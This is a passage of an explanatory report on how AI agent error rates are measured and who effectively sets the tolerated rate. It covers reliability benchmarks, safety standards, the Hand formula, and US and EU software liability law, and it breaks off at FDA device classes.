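# Who sets the acceptable error rate for deployed AI agents

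## What an error rate measures and what can set one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending a prescription or changing a file, with limited human direction. All agents make mistakes. An agent's error rate is the share of its decisions or tasks that are wrong, and its tolerated error rate is the highest rate at which it can stay in use in practice. No single body sets the tolerated rate. Courts, regulators, licensing boards, insurers, buyers and consumers each have some influence over it. Through it, they influence both the developer, which builds the model or product, and the deployer, which uses the agent with its own customers, patients or staff.

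An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one error and who judges it. If an agent gets one message in a hundred wrong, nearly one in ten of its ten-message conversations will contain an error. The judging can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Some of those tasks had faulty answer keys, so an agent could do the right thing and be marked wrong.

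An agent's error rate is usually compared with the human baseline, the error rate of the people who otherwise do the task. Sometimes an employer's own standard is used instead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group applies to its employees.

### Long tasks and repeated ones

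Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the task has 50 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the agent has a 0.99^50, or about 60%, chance of completing the task correctly. It would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time, or make about one error in 5,000 steps, to complete 99% of such tasks correctly. Real agents can do better than this if they notice and fix their errors, or worse because an early error may make later ones more likely.

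Errors also compound when an agent repeats a task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance of succeeding in all of eight independent runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k do. Pass@k suits a programmer who asks for five drafts and keeps the best one, but an airline whose agent handles thousands of refunds a week, with one attempt at each, needs something much closer to pass^k.

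The 43% figure, though, assumes that the agent has a 90% chance of solving every task. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also scores 90%, but it solves 90% of tasks on all eight runs. Most deployers would much prefer this agent, because they can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between what current models can get right at least once and what they get right every time. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and estimated, for each family, the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers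 in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and in every family they could be relied on to get at least one of the sixteen answers right. On average, they got all sixteen right in only 85.8% of families.

Small gaps between models on a single try became large ones when all sixteen tries had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on one try (91.2% against 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on all sixteen (63.0% against 92.4%). Its 63% is still far above the roughly 23% expected if each try were independent, because failures cluster on the same questions. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

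These rates do not predict error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development. They also gave the models no tools, so the benchmark tests models and not agents. One person working alone answered 90.8% of the retained seed questions correctly, after the researchers had discarded every question that fewer than three in four people could solve. The best models score above this human baseline on a single try, though on a slightly different set of questions. People were weakest on arithmetic and logic and strongest on images, while the models showed the reverse. A deployer that replaces staff with a model at an equal error rate therefore gets different errors, and checks designed around human mistakes may miss them.

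### Reliability apart from accuracy

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated length of time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents do not yet fit this definition. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of conditions over which to compute the probability. The researchers propose twelve measurable proxies for reliability, grouped under four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

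| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same behaviour on repeated runs | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Steady performance when conditions change | Tool faults; altered data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
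| Safety | Limited harm when something goes wrong | Compliance with constraints; severity of violations |

To measure outcome consistency, for example, an evaluator runs each task several times, computes (2p − 1)² for each task, and averages the results over all tasks. Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task with three successes in five runs has a p of 0.6 and scores 0.04. Four successes score 0.36. Five successes and zero successes both score 1, because an agent that always fails is as consistent as one that always succeeds.

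The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on the 26 τ-bench tasks and the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent ran each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected faults into the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

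Calibration improved. When a recent model gives 80% confidence, it tends to be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, did not improve noticeably on GAIA. An agent that gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers has no basis for choosing which cases to escalate, that is, to hand to a human instead of deciding itself.

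The main finding comes from only two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, and newer models have come out since. Some of the lag may also come from the consistency formula. If an agent goes from always failing a hard task to solving it half the time, it has improved, but its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. These limits don't change the broader point that two agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in how a deployer could use them.

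Severity is the clearest example of that difference. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes misfiles documents while the other sometimes permanently deletes them. Their safety score accounts for severity by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the product from 1. They leave this score out of the overall reliability average because, they argue, averaging would hide rare catastrophes. In the τ-bench runs, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

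### Time horizons and the 50% bar

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the 50% time horizon, the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, publishes estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

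Requiring a higher success rate sharply shortens the horizon. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a figure tdo (2025) relayed from METR in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Extending a logistic curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could swing the result. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. The half-minute estimate is therefore only a rough guide to how fast the horizon shrinks.

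An agent may consistently succeed or consistently fail at particular tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The apparent conflict with Rabanser and colleagues comes from two different senses of "reliability". In METR's sense, an agent becomes more reliable when it finishes more long tasks. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure reliability separately from the success rate.

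### Numerical targets and the evidence they need

Some older industries write down the failure rates they tolerate. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator's target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. For industrial safety systems, such as a valve that must shut when pressure gets too high, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A guide from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the failure bands for systems that face at most one demand a year. SIL 1 allows up to one dangerous failure in 10 demands. The band for SIL 4, the strictest level, runs from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a probability below 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too strict because it uses the band's lower limit instead of its upper one.

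For systems in frequent or continuous use, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead, as the manufacturer Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* A busy agent would be more like these systems than like an emergency valve. In both modes, the target covers only dangerous failures, and the permitted rate falls as the stakes rise. An overall figure such as "95% accurate" doesn't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones or account for the stakes.

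A target is useful only if someone can show that a system meets it. The rule of three estimates how many failure-free trials that takes. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. Aviation's target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers cannot confirm a rate that low by counting failures alone, so they also model how each part can fail and put strict requirements on how the software behaves.

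Tests of agents tend to be far smaller. In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) had agents reconfigure a simulated computer network and checked for damage to services already running on it. They found none in pilots of 20, 6 and 4 runs for each way of connecting the agent to the network. By the rule of three, 20 runs without damage are still consistent with a damage rate of up to about 15%. The rule is inaccurate for only four runs, where the exact upper bound is 53%. *ANI-Gamut* presents the work as a pilot and uses the rule of three to plan how many runs a proper test would need.

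In their other result, an agent with raw command-line access failed one task all six times, while the same model succeeded all six times when it worked through an interface that checked each request and could undo it. This bears on who is responsible for an error rate, because the rate depends on the whole deployment and the deployer can change it without changing the model.

### Five influences on the tolerated rate

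Tort law deals with errors after they cause harm. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which an injured person can sue. Under negligence, the defendant pays if it caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care, and the court considers the custom of the trade as part of the evidence of what care was reasonable. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect caused even if it was careful, but the injured person still has to prove the defect. Neither doctrine specifies an acceptable error rate, so a firm learns what rate the courts will tolerate from the cases it and its competitors lose.

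A procurement contract can set a maximum error rate before anything goes wrong. A large buyer can demand this limit, test the product against it and withhold payment if the product exceeds it. A small buyer usually gets the vendor's standard terms, which often cap the vendor's liability.

Insurers influence the acceptable error rate through the premiums they charge and the conditions they attach to coverage. They can also exclude a kind of loss from a policy, in which case the deployer must either bear those losses itself or not run the agent.

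Licensing covers both products and people. A regulator can keep a medical device off the market until its maker supplies evidence of accuracy, and a licensing board can discipline a doctor or lawyer who relies on a bad tool. The threat of losing a licence can be a stronger deterrent than any likely award of damages.

Consumer tolerance can set an error rate without any institution, because people stop using a product that keeps getting things wrong. It works best when people can easily spot errors and switch products. It does little for someone who cannot tell that an answer is false, or who never chose the agent, like a patient whose clinic has installed one.

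### How much care is worth paying for

Judge Learned Hand set out a rule of thumb for how much care is enough in negligence law in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A precaution is required when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. If the precaution only reduces the risk, B is compared with the expected harm it prevents. Courts seldom put figures into the formula, but AI agents make so many decisions that one can do so for them.

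If a firm's agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, one percent of them are wrong, and each error costs a customer 50 dollars, then the 1,000 errors cost customers 50,000 dollars a year. A check that halves the errors prevents 25,000 dollars of that loss, so under the Hand formula the firm should adopt the check if it costs less than 25,000 dollars a year, or 25 cents a decision.

Now suppose that the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, perhaps because most customers never notice the error or don't think 50 dollars is worth a claim. The check now saves the firm just 5,000 dollars, so it will spend no more than that if it considers only its own accounts. It would turn down a check priced at 12,000 dollars, even though the check would leave the firm and its customers 13,000 dollars better off in total.

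The same reasoning gives a tolerated error rate. Suppose the firm adds checks one at a time, each costing $4,000 a year and halving the remaining errors.

| Check | Error rate afterwards | Loss it prevents | Firm's saving if it bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5% | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Second | 0.25% | $12,500 | $2,500 |
| Third | 0.125% | $6,250 | $1,250 |
| Fourth | 0.0625% | $3,125 | $625 |

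With the same agent and the same prices, a firm that bears the whole loss buys three checks and accepts an error rate of 0.125%, while a firm that bears a fifth of it buys one check and accepts 0.5%, four times as high.

In theory, the firm would add the third check under either negligence or strict liability, provided it had to answer for every loss the rule covers. Customers would bear the 6,250 dollars lost to the remaining 125 errors under negligence, because the firm took due care, but the firm would pay under strict liability. In practice, tort law may not cover a purely financial loss like this one. Under the economic loss rule, customers can generally recover such losses only through their contract, which the firm usually drafts.

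The 50-dollar loss per error is the least certain number in the example. If one error in a thousand costs 100,000 dollars, the average loss per error is about 150 dollars and the first check is worth three times as much. An auditor who looked at 300 errors would have about a 74% chance of finding none of these costly ones.

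## Software sold without liability for its defects

American software makers pay for little of the harm their defects cause, because courts enforce the licences that makers write, and tort law mostly leaves financial losses to those licences. No general statute exempts the makers from liability. In the 1990s, drafters working on the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law of sales that almost every state has adopted, tried to put this arrangement into statute by proposing a new article on software licences. The article became a separate model act that only Virginia and Maryland passed, but courts in other states reached much the same result without it.

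### Licences as contracts

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who says nothing about quality still gives an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If they aren't, the buyer can claim consequential damages, such as lost profits. Software makers use their licences to disclaim the warranty and exclude these damages. But when software was sold in boxes, most buyers first saw the licence after they had paid, and lawyers disagreed about whether its terms were binding.

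The leading decision in favour of software makers is *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. ProCD spent over $10 million compiling more than 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It charged the public about $150 and businesses more, and its consumer licence forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that a seller may put licence terms inside the box, with a notice of them on the outside, if the buyer can return the software for a refund. He found that Zeidenberg had accepted the terms by using the program after the licence appeared on the screen.

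Judge Easterbrook's reasoning extended to defects, although nobody in the case complained of one. Without enforceable licence terms, Easterbrook wrote, sellers would owe a broad warranty and consequential damages, which would "drive prices through the ceiling". Easterbrook gave no figures for this and expected competition among sellers to protect buyers from bad terms.

The law still limits sellers' power to disclaim liability in two ways. A disclaimer of merchantability must be conspicuous, which is why so many licences print it in capital letters. Courts also refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, roughly those so one-sided that they shock the conscience. The Code presumes that a cap on damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial losses.

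### A bid that came out $1.95 million too low

The Supreme Court of Washington's *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) applied this reasoning to an alleged defect. Mortenson, a national construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding software in July 1993. That December it used the software to price a hospital project in Seattle. The program displayed the same error message 19 times in one day, but Mortenson submitted the bid and won the job. It then found that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended.

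Timberline knew of a bug seven weeks before Mortenson's order. In an internal memo from May 1993, its staff wrote that the bug appeared only when four conditions coincided, and concluded that it did not look like a major problem. Other customers ran into it, and Timberline sent some of them a newer version. Its lead programmer later acknowledged that following the four steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

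Mortenson sued for breach of warranty. Timberline pointed to its licence, which excluded lost profits and all other consequential losses and capped its total liability at the licence fee. Mortenson's staff said they had never seen the licence, because Timberline's dealer had opened the packages and installed the software. The court assumed this was true but still held Mortenson to the licence. The terms appeared on the diskette pouches and in the manuals, the start-up screen referred to them, and Mortenson had accepted them by using the program.

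The court also did not find the cap unconscionable. It reasoned that such a clause allocates unknown risks in advance, so a hidden defect that turns up later cannot make the clause unfair, especially in a commercial sale of an innovative product like software. Mortenson could therefore recover at most the price of its eight copies. No court decided whether the software was defective or how much Mortenson had lost. The loss was uncertain because a bid $1.95 million higher might not have won the job.

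The case could have gone the other way. The trial judge, who had also ruled for Timberline, remarked that the outcome might have been different in 1985. Justice Richard Sanders, dissenting, argued that the dealer had completed the contract by signing Mortenson's purchase order, so the licence that arrived later was only a proposal to change the deal. In *Step-Saver v. Wyse* (1991), a federal appeals court used much the same reasoning to refuse to enforce a licence printed on a box against a software reseller.

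In the summer of 1993, Timberline was in a similar position to the firm that bore only a fifth of its customers' losses in the earlier Hand-formula example, though Timberline's share was probably far smaller. If Mortenson had paid $10,000 for its copies, a figure chosen for illustration, the cap would have limited Timberline's liability to about 0.5 percent of a $1.95 million loss. Timberline would still have had its reputation to consider, but the licence gave it almost no financial reason to send the repaired version to everyone.

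### Why the customer cannot sue in tort instead

A customer with a weak contract claim might sue for negligence, which does not depend on the contract, but the economic loss rule usually prevents this. Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts* describes purely economic losses as those that don't come from "something broken or someone bleeding". Mortenson's loss was purely economic. Washington's Supreme Court had already held in 1994, in *Berschauer/Phillips v. Seattle School District*, that a building contractor could not sue design professionals in negligence for such losses.

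Judges give two main reasons for the rule. Businesses can bargain over financial risk, and a buyer who accepted a low price in exchange for a cap on liability should not escape the cap by relabelling the claim. Financial losses also spread without natural limit, from a firm to its customers and to their customers. Courts make exceptions where the defendant owed a duty independent of the contract. In 2013, Washington's Supreme Court let property owners sue their engineer for negligence on that basis, a decision Miller Nash lamented in its title.

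Strict liability presents a further problem because it applies only to products. In 1998 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law guide many courts, defined a product as tangible personal property or something else distributed and used in a similar way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be. The question was less troublesome in contract law, where both sides in *Mortenson* agreed that software counted as goods under the Code, which also allowed Timberline to limit its liability.

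These barriers are weakest when software physically injures someone. A car with faulty software is plainly a product, and a jury has returned a large verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system.

### CrowdStrike and Delta

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' Windows computers by sending them a faulty update to its Falcon software. The update had passed the company's own validation checks. Gizmodo puts the estimated cost to Fortune 500 companies alone at $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million in fuel savings.

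Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October, accusing CrowdStrike of releasing the update without even minimal testing and to all its customers at once instead of in stages. Delta also alleged that CrowdStrike had entered its computers without permission, because Delta had opted out of automatic updates. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed much of the suit to proceed, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported.

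Delta's lawyers saw the surviving claims as a way around the contract. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Ellerbe let Delta pursue gross negligence and computer trespass, threw out part of its fraud claim and was not persuaded by its general arguments against the economic loss rule. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. Gross negligence means failing to take even slight care, and Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse it. If Delta proves only ordinary carelessness, the contract is likely to govern. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any award in the single-digit millions, less than 2% of the $500 million Delta claims.

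Beyond the dispute over the cap, CrowdStrike, like Microsoft, blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems and refusal of help. In its report for the quarter to 30 April, CrowdStrike (2026) listed the suit as still in discovery, when the parties exchange evidence before trial.

The stranded passengers sued CrowdStrike for the cost of hotels, new flights, medication and missed work. They had no contract with the company, so no liability cap applied to them, but they still lost. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that Judge Robert Pitman found their claims preempted, meaning that federal law displaced the state law they relied on. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. Pitman reasoned that state tort suits against an airline's cybersecurity supplier would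 have much the same effect as regulating the airline. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026.

United Airlines sought payment from its own insurers. Romero (2026) reports that their coverage begins only after the airline has absorbed $50 million of loss (*Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). One insurer, Homesite, has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, alleging that United wrongly counted money it had already recovered from third parties towards the $50 million.

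CrowdStrike has recorded about $196 million in expenses from the outage, less than 4% of the estimated loss to the Fortune 500. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, records $60.1 million and $117.7 million over two financial years, after insurance, and the following quarter added $18.1 million. The total includes legal and professional fees, so customers received less than that. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects insurance to cover all of them. It also gave customers commitment packages, whose cost is not in the total. Courts have dismissed its shareholders' suits.

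Suppose that one update in 10,000 would cause an outage this large, and that better testing would always catch it. Under the Hand formula, customers' losses would then justify spending up to $540,000 on testing each update. A company that counted only its own $196 million would stop at about $20,000. The real gap is probably smaller because CrowdStrike also risked losing customers, although CRN reported that it kept beating its quarterly expectations after the outage.

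### The 2023 proposal to shift liability

In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration argued that software makers used their market position to disclaim liability by contract, which left them too little reason to build secure products. It promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability and set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that followed recognised secure-development practices would have had a safe harbour from liability.

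The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, held a symposium with legal scholars in 2024, but the Biden administration left office in January 2025 without getting a liability law through Congress. That June, President Trump removed requirements from a Biden executive order that would have made federal software suppliers submit evidence of secure development. Those requirements concerned only government purchasing, but they were the closest thing to a substitute for a liability law.

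The proposal dealt with insecure software, meaning software that attackers can exploit. Even if Congress had acted on it, it probably would not have covered a program that produces a wrong bid without showing an error.

### Arguments over the exemption

The price argument from *ProCD* is stronger when the same defect causes much larger losses for some customers than for others. Suppose 1,000 customers buy a $100 program, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of hitting a serious bug. The bug would cost 990 of them $100 each and ten large contractors $1 million each, so the total expected loss is $10,099 a year. If the maker had to cover these losses and charged everyone the same, the price would rise by about $10. An ordinary customer would then pay $10 for cover worth 10 cents, while each contractor would get cover worth $1,000 for the same $10. A contractor knows how much it could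 lose and can check its bids or buy insurance, so it may make sense to leave the loss with the contractor.

Only the maker can fix the bug. A fix that costs $5,000 a year is worth making because it prevents more than $10,000 of loss. But a maker whose liability stops at the purchase price expects to pay out only $100 a year, so it has no reason to make the fix unless customers would otherwise leave. The contractors could pool their money to pay for the fix if they knew about the bug, but Mortenson learned of Timberline's memo only after suing.

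Easterbrook's reliance on competition has the same problem. Buyers can compare prices and features but not the number of undiscovered bugs, so a seller that offered a generous warranty would find it hard to show what buyers got for the higher price. Sellers seldom compete on warranty terms anyway. Timberline presented unrebutted evidence that licences like its own were used throughout the software industry.

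Defenders of the exemption also argue that software makers, unlike makers of cars or drugs, can repair every copy almost at once, so heavy liability would delay useful releases to prevent errors that a later update could fix cheaply. This argument is persuasive for minor faults that users notice and can wait out, but much less so when the harm happens before the repair, as in Mortenson's bid. Updates can also spread faults as fast as they fix them, as when a CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in a single morning.

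Full liability might not be better, since makers might respond by refusing to sell to hospitals or airlines, or by exhaustively testing less important features. But the usual argument for the exemption depends on customers having accepted the risk and being able to manage it, and the passengers in the CrowdStrike case had not accepted the risk and could not manage it.

### The same terms in AI contracts

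AI developers have adopted the standard software licence with little change. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the twelve months before the event that led to the claim, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. The cap did not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the indemnities described below. For individual users, OpenAI's terms of use capped liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months.

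A deployer that paid $5,000 a month could therefore have recovered at most $60,000. If its agent made Mortenson's $1.95 million mistake, that would cover about 3% of the sum, and the exclusion of indirect losses might rule out even that.

The liability cap matters less than the lack of any promise about accuracy. OpenAI supplied the service "as is", did not warrant that its output would be correct, and made the customer responsible for checking that output, with human review where appropriate. An agent could be wrong 5% or 20% of the time without breaching such a contract. Unless the customer negotiated a maximum error rate, it would have no claim for the cap to limit.

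OpenAI did accept one kind of risk by agreeing to defend business customers against other people's claims that its service infringed intellectual property, and to pay the resulting costs. In late 2023 it extended this indemnity to output from its programming interface and its enterprise product. There were exceptions, for instance where the customer knew that the output was likely to infringe, had modified it or had ignored the safety features. The indemnity did not cover other kinds of claim, such as a patient's claim over an agent's advice.

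Liability then passes to the deployer, which may try to pass it on. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. A deployer that cannot do the same may turn to its insurer, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage.

### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear under the old rules whether software on its own was a product. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the update of these rules to 2024. The update, Directive 2024/2853, defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or reaches it through the cloud. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern older ones.

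The directive binds member states, which must each write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany has done so, and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new German law covers apps, software and AI systems from that day and lets consumers claim for lost data. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

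The manufacturer is liable first, and a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand counts as one. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU or, if there is neither, against the company that stores and ships the product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product after its sale is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. A deployer that only uses an agent with its own customers is not a manufacturer, so claims against it depend on national law.

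No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so a cap like Timberline's or OpenAI's would have no effect. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update it supplied or a necessary safety update it failed to supply. This removes much of the legal advantage of releasing software early and fixing it later.

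The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. If a company builds such a component into a commercial product, the company is liable for the defects the component causes in that product, and the volunteers who wrote it are not.

#### Proving the defect

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because the developer of an AI system holds most of the relevant evidence, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

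The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. In complex cases, where the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link despite disclosure, the court must also presume the defect or link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

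Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though states may restrict it. The defence will be hard to use for ordinary AI errors, because a developer that publishes its model's error rate can hardly argue that nobody could have known the model makes errors.

#### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for work. Claimants can recover financial losses that follow from a covered injury, such as wages lost while in hospital, but not purely financial losses.

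The directive therefore has less effect on the American cases than its reputation suggests. The table assumes the same events happened in the EU after the new rules took effect, and it leaves out claims under other laws.

| Loss | United States | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortenson's low bid | Licence fee at most | Nothing, because the claimant is a company with a financial loss |
| Delta's cancelled flights | Undecided; CrowdStrike expects a cap in the single-digit millions | Nothing, for the same reason |
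| A passenger's hotel bill | Nothing from CrowdStrike | Nothing, because the loss is purely financial |
| Injury from a prescribing agent's error | Depends on proof of negligence, or on whether the court treats the agent as a product | Compensation, if the agent was defective |
| Family photos that an agent deletes for good | Usually whatever the contract allows | Compensation for the resulting loss |

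#### No error rate in the directive

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The directive does not fix an error rate. The judge considers how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. A better version that comes out later does not by itself make the old one defective.

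It is unclear how courts will apply this test to a system that is usually right. Suppose a prescribing agent makes a dangerous error in one case in 10,000 and doctors make one in 3,000. If a judge treats the single wrong prescription as the defect, the manufacturer pays for every injury the agent causes, however rare. If the judge looks at the agent as a whole, the manufacturer may owe nothing, because the agent is safer than doctors. But the judge must then decide what error rate a patient is entitled to expect, and that rate could be stricter than the doctors'. The directive permits either approach, so until courts rule on such cases, developers cannot tell from the text what error rate the law tolerates.

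The Commission's second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have reached further. It covered claims that require proof of fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the directive could have helped some claims for purely financial loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European business that loses money through an agent's error therefore still depends on its contract and on national fault law, without the directive's help in proving its case.

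### AI as a product in American law

American courts have begun to consider the same question without a new statute. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, allowed most of the suit to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

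The line between design and expression may be difficult to apply to AI agents. Poor age checks are plainly design. A false sentence in an answer looks more like expression, although it results from how the developer trained the model. An agent's error is easier to describe as a design defect when it is an action, such as deleting a file or sending a prescription. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the question. The case also concerned a death, so the ruling did not weaken the economic loss rule.

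Two Senate bills from 2025, neither of which has become law, would settle parts of the question in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give developers immunity from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish and update technical information about their models. The professionals would remain responsible for checking the output.

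## Medical devices and the accuracy regulators ask for

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its main powers over devices in 1976, and most makers need the agency's permission before they can sell one. Someone outside the company therefore reviews the evidence before the first sale, which never happened with Timberline's bidding program.

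### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products like bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers devices of moderate risk, and class III covers devices whose failure can kill, such as pacemakers and heart valves.

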